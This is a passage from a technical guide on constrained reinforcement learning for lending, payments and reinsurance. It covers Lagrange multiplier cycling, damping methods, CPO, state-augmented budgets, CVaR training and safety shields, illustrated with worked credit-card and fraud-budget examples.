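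A smaller step size narrows the swing but doesn't end it. The rises are still three times as large as the falls, so the program needs three cautious rounds to offset each aggressive one. The early breaches also last longer. Until the multiplier first returns to zero, it equals η times the total overspend so far. With a step size of 0.02, it reaches 1.5 only after 25 aggressive rounds and 75 million of excess expected loss. In a simulator, these rounds use only computing time, but on a real card book they would be disastrous.

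### What zero duality gap guarantees

For any multiplier λ, the best value of the Lagrangian, called the dual function D(λ), is at least as high as the best reward within the budget. The minimum of D is therefore an upper bound on that reward, and the difference between the two is the duality gap. If there is a gap, no multiplier makes D(λ) equal to the best reward within the budget.

Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition). The lender meets both conditions, and its cautious policy satisfies the second by losing 1 million against a cap of 2 million. D is the larger of 4 + λ and 10 − 3λ, so its lowest value is 5.5, at λ = 1.5. The most the lender can earn within the cap is also 5.5 million.

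The proof depends on mixing policies. For any two policies, there is a third whose expected reward and expected costs are weighted averages of theirs. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, and a multiplier exists for every point on the curve. If the lender had to choose only one of its two policies, the most it could earn within the cap would be 4 million, while the lowest value of D would still be 5.5 million, leaving a gap of 1.5 million.

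Neural networks can't represent every possible policy, so Paternain and colleagues also bound the gap when a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within an error ε. The bound is proportional to ε / (1 − γ). For the two monthly discount factors in So's credit card study, 0.99 and 0.995, 1 / (1 − γ) is 100 and 200, so looking further ahead doubles this part of the bound. They also note that many networks in use output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. Such a network could not learn to offer a limit of 1,000 to three quarters of a group and 5,000 to the rest, and would instead spread its offers around a single middle value.

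The same paper includes a convergence result for alternating policy and multiplier steps. It assumes that the learning algorithm gets within a fixed distance of the best policy for every multiplier, which nobody can check for a large card book. Even if this assumption holds, the result covers the value of D at the last multiplier, not whether the last policy meets the limit. In the lender's cycle, D takes the values 6.0, 5.8, 5.6 and 5.8, all close to the optimum of 5.5, but the last policy is 3 million over budget.

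Their test was a small grid with a safe and an unsafe bridge, where the program had to avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. Solving each policy step exactly effectively eliminated the gap. Making a single rough policy update per round closed it more slowly, and a very coarse policy failed to learn the task. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) starts from the same theorem but makes the multipliers part of the state.

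### What randomising means for identical borrowers

The lender's best policy under the cap uses the aggressive option with probability one quarter. Two borrowers with the same income, balance and score could therefore receive different credit limits because of a random number. The lender could not point to anything about the borrowers that explains the difference. A complaint handler would also need a record of the random draw to check whether the system had worked correctly.

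Better information about customers can reduce the number whose limits must be decided by lottery. At a given multiplier λ, the lender should raise a customer's limit whenever the extra profit exceeds λ times the extra expected loss. If the ratio of extra profit to extra expected loss differs between customers, the lender can raise limits from the highest ratio down until it has used the budget, and only customers exactly at the cut-off need a random draw. A model as coarse as So's treats everyone in the same score and limit bands as identical, so the draw could affect thousands of people.

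The lender can also refuse to randomise. With only the two policies available, it would keep the cautious one and give up 1.5 million a year in expected earnings. The lender should make that business decision deliberately, rather than let it be an accidental result of how the training code is written.

### Damping the swings

In the example, the program jumps between two policies, neither of which exactly meets the risk limit, so any rule that raises the multiplier during every breach and lowers it whenever there is room will keep changing it. A PPO policy can do better because it outputs probabilities and changes them gradually. Let p be its probability of choosing the aggressive policy. p rises while the multiplier is below 1.5, and the multiplier rises while p is above 0.25. p therefore peaks when the multiplier reaches 1.5. The multiplier peaks later, when p has fallen back to 0.25, and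 continues to push p down. The two circle around the solution, and the policy changes fastest when it exactly meets the limit.

Researchers have proposed several ways to damp this motion and have tested them mostly on Safety Gym and its successor Safety-Gymnasium, which use simulated robots rather than financial data. In the navigation tasks, a robot must reach a goal or press a button while avoiding hazards. In the velocity tasks, it must move forward without exceeding a speed limit. A breach shows up as a cost within the same short episode, whereas a loan may take years to default.

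Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, borrowed from engineering the kind of controller found in thermostats. The ordinary multiplier responds only to the accumulated overspend, which engineers call integral control. PID control adds a proportional term for the current overspend and a derivative term for how quickly the cost is rising:

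λ = max(0, K_P · current overspend + K_I · accumulated overspend + K_D · latest rise in cost)

The three constants K set the strength of each term. With the proportional term, the multiplier is already above 1.5 when p is too high, so p starts falling earlier. Stooke and colleagues reported the best results on Safety Gym at the time, and PID control became a standard baseline.

In January 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, replaced PID with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). Their method has two additions. A temporary budget starts at the policy's current cost and tightens smoothly towards the real one, so the multiplier doesn't have to close a large gap at once. A second component continually estimates how much of the movement in cost comes from noise and from changes in the policy, and corrects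 the multiplier for it. They measured how often training was in breach on two of the robot tasks, with several underlying learning algorithms:

| Algorithm and task | Ordinary multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, CarPush | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG, RacecarGoal | 71% | 72% | 68% |

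TRPO and DDPG are older alternatives to PPO. The improvement is clear in most rows, but even in the best one the policy breaches the limit for more than a quarter of training. The temporary budget also allows early violations by design, so the method is unsuitable for learning on real customers. For finished policies in a swimming task, the violation rate with PPO was 14% under ADRC and 28% under PID. With TRPO, it was 12% under ADRC and 38% under PID.

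The paper presents the method as robust to its settings, and I would read its own figures less generously.

Changing one control constant from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate on RacecarGoal from 20% to 70%. All of these rates are lower than PID's 79% in the same test, but the difference between 20% and 70% would matter a great deal to a lender.

Another repair is to use an augmented Lagrangian, which subtracts a further penalty proportional to the square of the overspend. Researchers have also applied this method to portfolio limits. In the example of the two-policy lender, the ordinary Lagrangian at a multiplier of 1.5 is 5.5 for every value of p, so maximising it does not lead the program to p = 0.25. Subtracting (ρ/2) · (4p − 1)², where 4p − 1 is the overspend and ρ sets the strength of the penalty, makes p = 0.25 the only best choice. With ρ = 1 and a starting multiplier of 0, the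 first round gives p = 0.625 and an overspend of 1.5 million. The update adds ρ times the overspend to the multiplier, which raises it to 1.5. The second round then gives p = 0.25, though real problems are not linear and will not settle in two rounds.

In May 2026, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, combined this penalty with a separate multiplier for every state. A single multiplier charges the same price everywhere, which can make a policy too timid in safe states and too bold in dangerous ones. A lender might want a higher price of risk for customers who are already close to default. Since there are too many states to list, a neural network outputs the multiplier for each one. Earlier networks of this kind swung badly, because correcting the price in one state also changed it in similar states.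 The new method first calculates a target for each state,

target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρ · F(s))

where F(s) measures expected future violations from state s, and then fits the network to these targets as in ordinary supervised learning.

The experiments tested the new method on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five random seeds each. The baselines were a single multiplier, an earlier multiplier network, PID control and another augmented Lagrangian, among others, all built on the same learning algorithm. The new method had the best combination of reward and cost averaged across tasks, and its training curves fluctuated less than those of the earlier network. Its convergence proof assumes that reward is concave and violations are convex in the policy, which is generally not true of neural-network policies. The experiments also relaxed the strict limit of zero expected violations to a tolerance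 of 0.1.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, published in June 2026, add a temporary surcharge to the multiplier during a breach:

effective multiplier = λ + α · overspend / (squared gradient of the cost)

The gradient measures how strongly the cost responds to small changes in the policy network. If it responds weakly, the surcharge is large, because the policy must change a lot to get back within the limit. If it responds strongly, a small surcharge is enough and a large one would overshoot. The surcharge disappears once the policy is within budget, and α sets how forceful it is. They compared CSPO with 11 baselines on nine tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. Four of the tasks show how uneven the results are, with the reward first and the cost in brackets:

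| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) |
| Ant | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) |
| Hopper | 1,692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) |

CSPO does best on the first three, but PID gets far more reward on HalfCheetah while staying within the limit. Damping can also sacrifice reward, and PID loses most of it on PointGoal. Belouadah and colleagues used an α of 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for velocity tasks. They warn that the surcharge depends on accurate gradients, which are hard to get when costs are sparse. Credit losses that occur in one year out of twenty are an example of very sparse costs.

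### How much the multiplier matters

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained policies on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds for each. For each task, they plotted the reward achievable at each level of cost. They then compared the best fixed multiplier for a given limit with multipliers adjusted by the ordinary update and by PID control. The study took 2,480 training runs and about 57,000 hours of processor time.

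Results were highly sensitive to the multiplier, and the best value differed widely between tasks. Neither automatic update was consistently better. Which one did best depended on both the task and the cost limit, because tightening the limit slightly reduced reward much more at some limits than at others. A benchmark result at one limit is therefore weak evidence about results at another, even for the same robot.

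For the two-policy lender, the curve is a straight line with a slope of 1.5, the extreme case of sensitivity to the multiplier. A fixed multiplier of 1.49 gives an expected loss of 5 million, while 1.51 gives 1 million. Before setting a cap, a real lender could run a smaller version of this study in its simulator to show the risk committee how much each extra million of permitted loss earns and where a small error in the multiplier would do the most damage.

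*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found Lagrangian methods sensitive to the step size, especially those that use a network of multipliers. According to *Lagrangian Methods* in the documentation for OmniSafe, an open-source library of these algorithms, a large initial multiplier or step size may lead to low reward, while small ones may lead to breaches.

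### Warning signs in a training log

For each round, a useful log includes the multiplier, the cost, the reward and the share of applications approved. The cost should be the value for that round alone, since a running average can completely hide a cycle like the lender's.

| What the log shows | Likely cause | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| The multiplier keeps climbing and the cost stays over budget | No policy can meet the limit, or the policy has stopped learning | Train a policy to minimise the cost alone |
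| The multiplier stays at zero | The limit has no effect, or the code is not recording the cost | Run a policy that should clearly breach the limit |
| The multiplier and the cost swing in a regular rhythm | The multiplier's step size is too large, or the policy adapts too slowly | Reduce the step size or make more policy updates per round |
| The reward and the cost both collapse after a jump in the multiplier | The program is refusing almost everyone | Look at the approval rate and the initial multiplier |
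| The cost is zero in many batches and very high in a few | Losses are too rare for the batch size | Simulate downturns separately and weight them |
| Runs with different random seeds end on opposite sides of the limit | Training has not settled | Compare the multipliers and costs over the last part of each run |

The first sign would appear if the lender's cap were 0.5 million. The program would soon choose the cautious policy in every round, but the multiplier would keep rising by 0.1 per round indefinitely. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) lists further causes of swings under PID control. Too large a proportional constant makes the multiplier oscillate, and too large a derivative constant makes it react to noise.

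Belouadah and colleagues suggest three measures that summarise a log well. Violation frequency is the share of rounds in breach, counted after the first 30% of training. Time to safety is the number of rounds a breach lasts, and reward preservation is how much of the reward remains after the recovery. The lender's cycle has a violation frequency of 25% and a time to safety of one round. Without violation frequency, a long run with an average cost exactly on budget would look fine.

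### Choosing the policy to keep

The last policy isn't necessarily the best, so the lender should save a copy after every round, or at least several copies from each swing of the multiplier. It can then test each copy on the same set of new simulated years, with downturns given their proper weight. The multiplier isn't used in this test or in service, so a deployed policy that starts to lose too much will carry on until something else stops it.

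The lender should discard every copy whose cost could plausibly exceed the budget, given the error in the estimate, and keep the highest earner among the rest. A policy whose true cost is exactly at the limit will almost always fail this test, because the allowance for error takes it over budget. Training with a lower budget leaves room for that allowance, and the multiplier gives the expected earnings lost per unit cut from the budget. If the two-policy lender trains with a budget of 1.6 million instead of 2 million, and the multiplier is 1.5, it gives up 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 million in expected earnings.

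Choosing the best of many copies also favours those that were lucky in the test. The lender should therefore test the winner again on new simulated years and report the figures from the second test.

If none of the saved policies comes close to the best achievable earnings, the lender can keep several and assign each account to one of them at random. Keeping all four policies from one full cycle gives an expected loss of 2 million and earnings of 5.5 million, in line with the theory. Averaging the four networks' weights would not give the same result, because it does not average their behaviour. Random assignment can again give identical borrowers different limits, so the people responsible for the lending policy should approve the random assignment before release.

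## Alternatives to Lagrange multipliers during training

A Lagrange multiplier rises only after a policy has gone over budget, which is why the two-policy lender's training kept returning to an expected loss of 5 million. Other methods predict the losses under an updated policy before making the update, or include the remaining budget in the state. In CVaR training, the program measures and learns from the worst outcomes instead of the average.

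### Checking each update in advance

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced the best-known method of the predictive kind, CPO. In each round, the program runs its current policy πₖ in a simulator, estimates the reward advantage A and the cost advantage A_C of each action, and looks for a new policy π that solves

maximise E[ A(s, a) ]

subject to C(πₖ) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

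and average KL divergence between π and πₖ ≤ δ

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the action probabilities have moved, so δ limits the size of the update. In both averages, the actions come from the new policy but the states come from the old one, which introduces the approximation error. The program uses the old policy's states because it has no data yet on which states the new policy would reach.

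Suppose a card lender reviews each account twice. The old policy has a 10% chance of raising the limit at each review, and an account that gets both increases costs the lender 100 on average. Ignoring discounting, the expected cost is 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1. A proposed policy doubles the chance at each review to 20%, so its true expected cost is 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4. CPO estimates 3, adding 1 to the old cost for the extra increases at the first review and 1 for those at the second. The estimate is too low because the second figure assumes that 10% of accounts reach the second review with a limit already raised, as under the old policy, when 20% do under the new one. If the budget is 3, the update passes CPO's check but exceeds the budget by a third.

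A step one tenth the size has one hundredth of the error. If the new policy raised limits 11% of the time, for example, the estimated cost would be 1.20 and the true cost 1.21.

Achiam and colleagues proved that an update can exceed the budget by at most

√(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the new policy's largest average cost advantage, in absolute size, in any state. With a δ of 0.01, this is about 1,400 times ε at a discount factor of 0.99 and 5,600 times ε at 0.995, the two monthly values in So's credit card study. A lender could not rely on such a loose bound. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, add that it also ignores errors in estimating the advantages.

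For a neural network, CPO approximates the reward and cost as linear and the KL divergence as quadratic, which makes the best step easy to calculate. It then shortens the step until the estimates meet the limit. If no allowed step can meet the limit, it takes one aimed only at reducing cost. The calculation produces a multiplier, but CPO computes it from scratch for every update, so past violations of the limit don't affect it.

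The two-policy lender has only one state, so the error in the card example cannot arise. CPO would raise the probability of the aggressive policy to one quarter and stop there, without the cycle. But batches without a downturn cause the same problem for CPO as for a multiplier, because any update then passes the check.

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots that had to stay inside a safe zone or avoid bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while a multiplier often corrected too much or too little. Fixed penalties did worse. On one task, a penalty of 1 led to huge costs and a penalty of 5 led to policies that earned no reward. Achiam and colleagues also trained a model to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state soon and added that probability to the cost, which left a margin that absorbed almost all of CPO's remaining error. A lender could leave a similar margin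 by adding the predicted probability that an account will fall behind to its cost. It should also log the predicted and measured cost of every update, since a growing gap between them means the steps are too large.

Lyapunov methods start from a policy that already keeps expected cost within the budget, such as the lender's existing rules. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) gives each state s an allowance L(s) for future cost. Under a new policy, the expected immediate cost plus the expected allowance of the next state must not exceed L(s). If this holds in every state and the starting allowance is within the budget, the total expected cost is also within the budget.

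Suppose the existing rules are expected to lose 1.4 million over twelve months and the budget is 2 million. Spreading the spare 0.6 million evenly lets each month's decisions add 50,000 to the existing rules' expected loss. The permitted policies are certain to include the best one only if the existing rules are already close to it, which is hard to verify. Jiang and colleagues object that both CPO and Lyapunov methods depend on estimates of future cost and enforce the limit poorly when those estimates are wrong.

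### Putting the remaining budget in the state

The cost already incurred needs much less estimation. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z to the state and update it after every step:

z₀ = d

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ_c

Here γ_c is the discount factor for costs. They set it to 1 in their experiments, so z is the budget minus the costs so far.

Take a payment firm with a quarterly fraud budget of 300,000 that loses 110,000 in the first month and 130,000 in the second:

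z₁ = 300,000 − 110,000 = 190,000

z₂ = 190,000 − 130,000 = 60,000

The firm has used 240,000 of its loss budget and enters the last month with 60,000 (20%) left, half of what it has been losing per month. The state should also include the time left, because 60,000 is tight for a month but ample for a day.

During training, the reward stays the same while z is zero or more. Once z falls below zero, a fixed penalty replaces the reward at every step. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the policy. Sootla and colleagues proved that, with an infinite penalty, the best policy stays within budget in every possible outcome, if any policy can. Actual training requires a finite penalty. In one of their tests, raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of breaches, but some returned at values of 10,000 and above, probably for numerical reasons.

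A fixed weighting of reward and cost cannot produce this behaviour. For example, in the third month the firm might choose between normal rules, with 100,000 of fraud, and strict rules, with 50,000 of fraud and less profit. If earlier fraud in the quarter totals 240,000, the firm needs the strict rules to stay within the limit, but if it totals only 160,000, the firm can use the normal ones. With a fixed weight λ, the firm picks the rules that maximise the month's profit minus λ times the month's fraud. Neither figure depends on earlier fraud, so it picks the same rules in both quarters, and either breaks the limit in the first or gives up profit in the second. A policy that receives z can choose different rules in each quarter.

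Fixed weights can fail for limits on averages as well. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that must spend at least one third of its time in each of two places and as much time as possible in another place between them. With most weights, the best policy breaks at least one of the requirements. With the only other choice of weights, all policies score the same, so maximizing the score does not identify the right one. The paper instead trains a policy for every value of the multipliers and keeps updating the multipliers after deployment. The multipliers track how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement, and the policy changes its behaviour in response. The long-run averages then meet the limits with probability one.

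That guarantee would not protect the two-policy lender. Its multiplier starts at zero and stays there through every quiet year, so the lender uses the aggressive policy until the first downturn and loses 100 million. With a step size of 0.2, the multiplier then jumps to 19.6, and the lender does not return to the aggressive policy until 46 quiet years have passed. The average loss eventually meets the limit, but the lender may fail before then. Continuing to update the multiplier makes more sense for frequent costs such as card fraud.

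Sootla and colleagues tested their method on simulated pendulums and robots with five random seeds. On the pendulum swing-up task, their policies stayed within budget in all test runs, while CPO and multiplier methods met the limit on average but broke it in some runs. On a harder navigation task, a few of their runs also broke the limit. On another task, when they removed z from the state but kept the penalty, the policy left much of its budget unused and performed worse. They also trained one policy on random budgets between 5 and 100, and it worked well at both budgets they tested, 40 and 80. A firm that changes its fraud budget might therefore avoid retraining.

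The method doesn't prevent breaches during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) proposes adjusting the starting budget automatically as training proceeds, which can reduce breaches. Limits that must hold at every step with certainty can also be difficult to compute with. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) cites hardness results for such limits, along with methods for approximate solutions.

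Payments raise two further problems. First, chargebacks arrive after the firm has approved the payment. If the 240,000 covers only confirmed fraud and earlier approvals will add another 30,000, the true remaining budget is 30,000. The firm should deduct expected fraud when it approves a payment and correct the figure later. Second, any payment might be fraudulent. With 60,000 left, the firm can guarantee that it stays within its limit only if the approved payments still open to chargeback total no more than 60,000. A large platform would have to block almost everything to achieve this, so a chance constraint is more realistic.

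Jiang and colleagues, who put the accumulated cost in the state, calculated a penalty large enough to guarantee compliance with a chance constraint. It equals the earnings lost by ruling out breaches altogether, divided by the product of the permitted probability and the cost limit. For the two-policy lender, with a 1% chance of losing over 50 million, this is 6 / (0.01 × 50) = 12 per unit of cost in a year that breaches the limit. A penalty just above 1.2 would be enough to make the lender choose the cautious policy. The formula guarantees compliance, but the lender gives up the 1.2 million in extra earnings that the limit allows.

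The quickest way to test a trained policy of this kind is to give it the same payments late in the quarter with z set to 100%, 50% and 20% of the budget. If it approves the same payments each time, it is ignoring the budget.

### Training on the worst outcomes

CVaR training applies the CVaR formula given earlier, which Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000, to simulated years. One round works as follows.

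1. The program simulates N years under its current policy and adds up the cost of each.
2. It sets η to the loss level that separates the worst share q of those years from the rest.
3. It estimates CVaR as η plus the total excess over η, divided by qN.
4. It changes the policy to reduce the excess, using a multiplier or a CPO-style update to enforce the limit. *TRC* (2023) takes the CPO route.

The state should include the accumulated cost, because a new loss counts only if it takes the year's total above η.

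At the 95% level, q is 5%, so only one simulated year in twenty provides information about which actions make a bad year worse. The other nineteen affect only where η lies. Tangri and Calliess show that the noise in a CVaR estimate, measured as its variance relative to the squared signal, is proportional to 1 / (qN). Moving from the worst 5% to the worst 1% therefore requires five times as many simulated years for the same precision.

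Suppose the two-policy lender chooses the aggressive policy with a probability of one quarter, which gives a true CVaR of 40 million, and simulates batches of 20 years. The CVaR estimate is the largest loss in the batch, which is zero in 36% of batches, 20 million in 42% and 100 million in 22%. The estimate is never close to 40 million, and the policy wrongly passes a 30 million limit in 78% of batches.

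Simulating downturns separately solves this sampling problem, as it does for methods that use a Lagrange multiplier. This isn't possible when the only data is a historical record, and a record without a downturn contains almost no information about the tail.

Tangri and Calliess propose a method, Canary, that uses every outcome. It relies on Cantelli's inequality, which limits the probability of a large loss using only the mean μ and variance σ² of the cost:

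P(C ≥ K) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (K − μ)²), for K above μ

They compared it with other methods under a chance constraint of 2% on three simulated tasks, with 30 seeds each. The table shows the share of runs that settled within the limit. The first method applies CPO to a cost of 1 for each breach and 0 otherwise.

| Method | Battery-limited robot | Navigation | Icy grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, counting breaches | 0% | 0% | 7% |
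| PPO with CVaR | 3% | 47% | 0% |
| CPO with CVaR | 0% | 87% | 53% |
| Canary | 100% | 87% | 87% |

Canary gives up reward for its reliability. On the navigation task, CPO with CVaR was equally reliable and earned a reward of 6.4, compared with Canary's 4.0. Similar caution would greatly reduce the two-policy lender's earnings. Under its 1% limit on the chance of losing over 50 million, the lender can give the aggressive policy a 20% share and earn 5.2 million. Capping CVaR over the worst 1% of years at 50 million instead reduces the share to 7.5% and earnings to 4.45 million. Using Cantelli's inequality reduces them further, to about 1.1% and 4.07 million.

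Assuming a normal distribution would be dangerous because it is far less cautious. On the battery task, this assumption gave a breach probability about two million times too low.

### ClauseLens: a test in reinsurance pricing

*ClauseLens* (Dong and Finlay, 2025) applies CVaR training to reinsurance, in which an insurer pays another company to take on part of its risk. For each request, the system retrieves relevant legal and contract clauses, adds them to the state and removes any terms the clauses forbid. A policy trained with PPO then chooses terms such as the share of losses to cover. The objective is to maximise CVaR, defined here as the average return in the worst 10% of outcomes, although the paper's title describes the system as CVaR-constrained. Lagrange multipliers enforce the actual constraints, which limit the expected frequency of violations.

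The data came from a simulator that drew hurricane losses from distributions calibrated on historical US data. The system searched a collection of 6,600 clauses, 900 of them synthetic. Training took 100,000 episodes, and the results cover 5,000 test episodes.

| System | Average return | CVaR of return, worst 10% | Quotes in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 4.7 | −8.4 | 17.2% |
| Reinforcement learning without clauses | 5.3 | −6.8 | 9.4% |
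| With clauses | 5.2 | −5.1 | 5.7% |
| With clauses and written explanations | 5.1 | −4.9 | 4.6% |

Dong and Finlay highlight a 51% reduction in violations, from 9.4% to 4.6%. All three learning systems use CVaR, so the comparison cannot show how much CVaR contributed. The clauses account for a fall to 5.7%, still above the 5% target. Only the version with explanations meets the target, and it is unclear why explanations should help, since a separate module with frozen weights writes them. The further drop may be due to differences between training runs.

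Some violations remain even though the system removes forbidden terms. In a manual check, 70% of these involved clauses that overlapped or applied only in part. The simulated insurers never respond to the prices they receive. Most of the regulatory clauses come from European and American solvency rules.

The simulator treats each request as an independent episode, which is a more serious limitation for a reinsurer because a real hurricane can trigger claims on many contracts at once. The CVaR in the table measures bad outcomes on individual quotes, and the company could still suffer a ruinous year across its whole book. Limiting that risk would require each episode to cover a full year of contracts exposed to the same storms.

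### Matching the method to the limit

| Limit | Method to try first | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, with few breaches during training | CPO | Small updates and reliable cost estimates |
| Expected cost, starting from existing rules that comply | Lyapunov method | Existing rules close to the best policy |
| Long-run average of a frequent cost | Multipliers that keep running in service | Prompt and regular cost data |
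| Total cost within a fixed period | Remaining budget in the state | Costs that are never negative and are known promptly |
| Small chance of a large loss | Canary, or CVaR as a stricter substitute | Acceptance of lower earnings |
| Average loss in the worst outcomes | CVaR training | Many simulated downturns of realistic size |

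## Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

A policy trained with any of these methods can still propose an action that breaches a limit. Training only changes how often this happens. A shield checks each proposed loan or payment against the limit before it goes out.

A useful shield often has to account for an action's later effects as well as compare today's figures with the limit, because an action that looks harmless now can make a later breach unavoidable.

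### Finding the states from which safety can last

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapts an idea from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Its construction has four parts.

1. A safety rule states in formal logic what must never happen.
2. A model of the environment lists everything the environment might do that matters to the rule. It needs no probabilities and can leave out all other detail.
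3. From these, a program computes the winning region, the set of states from which the system can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The program starts with every state that obeys the rule now, removes any state in which every action might lead outside the set, and repeats this until nothing more drops out.
4. A filter allows an action only if every next state that the model permits lies in the winning region.

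One example is a hot-water tank that must stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and once open it must stay open for three seconds. A check on the current level alone would allow the valve to open at 94 litres, but the tank could then reach 100 before the valve may close again. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

The shield guarantees that the system never breaks the rule, during or after training, however bad the policy is. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks no more than it has to, given the model. Both results assume that the real environment stays within the model. If the environment does something the model rules out, the construction counts the situation as already won and stops restricting actions. A lender should therefore add an alarm and a fallback for that case, such as granting no new credit until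 someone corrects the model.

### A card book with unused limits

Suppose a lender's drawn card balances may not exceed 100 million. Borrowers have drawn 80 million and can draw another 15 million at any time under their existing limits. The policy proposes 10 million of new limits.

A shield that checks only today's balance of 80 million approves the 10 million in new credit limits, since drawing them in full would raise the balance to only 90 million. But borrowers can also draw 15 million of unused credit under their existing limits, which would bring the balance to 105 million. If the balance hasn't changed by tomorrow, the same shield would approve another 10 million.

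To apply the construction, let D be the drawn balance, U the unused limits and g the new limits, all in millions. Borrowers may draw any part of U or repay any part of D, and a repayment raises U by the same amount. The lender can add limits but, for now, cannot withdraw them. If D + U is above 100, borrowers can breach the cap by drawing everything, and nothing the lender does later will prevent it. If D + U is at most 100, the lender can stay safe forever by granting nothing more. The winning region is therefore D + U ≤ 100, and the filter is

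D + U + g ≤ 100

With 80 million drawn and 15 million unused, the shield allows 5 million of the proposed 10 million.

This shield is strict, and a lender with the right to cancel unused limits could relax it. Suppose, with an invented figure, that borrowers never draw more than 40% of their unused limits before a cancellation takes effect. The condition becomes 80 + 0.4 × (15 + g) ≤ 100, which allows 35 million of new limits instead of 5 million. But if the lender grants all 35 million and borrowers draw 60% in a crisis, the balance reaches 110 million, above the 100 million cap, before the lender can stop it.

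The strict version can also fail if its model leaves out interest. At 1.5% a month, balances of 100 million that are already at their limits grow to 101.5 million after one month without repayments. The lender could keep a margin for interest, or count interest and fees toward each customer's limit and decline to add charges beyond it.

### Limits on actions and limits on predictions

The shield can calculate D + U + g from the proposed action and the lender's own records. It can check a maximum credit line per customer or a cap on one holding in a fund in the same way, and it can enforce all these limits exactly as long as the records are current. If two copies of the shield run on different servers, each may approve 5 million against the same 5 million of room. To prevent this, the shield must reserve the room before it releases an approval. Adding up all limits from the ledger every night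 would reveal any approval that the shield should have blocked.

A shield that limits loan defaults or payment fraud needs predictions, because nobody can calculate from an application whether the borrower will default, or from a payment whether it will prove fraudulent. The shield can exactly enforce the rule "approve only if the predicted default probability is at most 5%", but the rule limits only the predicted probability, so the actual default rate may be higher than 5%.

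A lender can sometimes limit a quantity it controls instead of the uncertain one, such as the amount at stake with each customer. This is of little use for total losses. If the lender recovers nothing from defaulters, it can guarantee a cap on losses only by lending no more than that amount, just as with the payment firm's fraud budget. Any realistic shield on losses therefore depends on a risk model.

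### Masking, replacement and projection

Once a shield has identified the permitted actions, it can enforce this restriction before or after the policy chooses an action. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, provide software for both.

Action masking sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero before the policy chooses, then scales up the other probabilities so that they add to one. Suppose a policy would keep a customer's limit with probability 0.2, raise it by 1,000 with probability 0.3 and raise it by 5,000 with probability 0.5. If the shield forbids the largest increase, the first two probabilities become 0.4 and 0.6. The learning algorithm must use these adjusted probabilities in its updates.

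Replacement happens after the policy chooses an action, and it works with any algorithm. If the policy picks a forbidden action, the shield substitutes a fixed safe one (such as leaving the limit unchanged), the least risky one, or the permitted action with the highest estimated value. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest having the policy rank several actions so that the shield can take the first safe one. Pranger and Könighofer warn that replacement can bias learning. For example, if the policy proposes a limit of 15,000, the shield reduces it to 10,000 and the program credits the resulting profit to the proposal, the policy learns the wrong value for a limit of 15,000.

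Masking suits a short list of actions. When the action is an amount or a set of amounts, projection replaces a forbidden action a by the nearest permitted action a′:

minimise ‖a′ − a‖² subject to a′ meeting every limit

Kushwaha and colleagues trace one version of projection to a "safety layer" that Dalal and colleagues proposed in 2018 for limits such as the maximum force in a robot's joints. Projection can also keep portfolio weights within an investment mandate.

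For a single customer, projection cuts a proposed limit of 15,000 to the maximum of 10,000. It can have side effects when it adjusts several amounts together. Suppose the policy proposes 4 million of new limits for salaried customers and 3 million for the self-employed, but the shield allows only 5 million in total. The nearest permitted action takes 1 million from each, leaving 3 million and 2 million. If the policy instead proposes 6 million and 0.5 million, the nearest permitted action gives all 5 million to salaried customers and none to the self-employed. Projection does not account for profit or fair treatment. Scaling both amounts down by the same percentage also keeps the total within 5 million and may be easier to defend.

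Projection gives an exact guarantee if the limits can be written as formulas in terms of the action and at least one action meets them all. If a formula includes a predicted loss, the safety of the projected action depends on how accurate the prediction is.

### Allowing a small probability of a breach

Alshiekh and colleagues' shield blocks any action that could lead to a breach. For a limit on fraud, that would mean blocking every payment. A probabilistic shield instead uses a model with transition probabilities and allows actions that carry a small risk of a breach.

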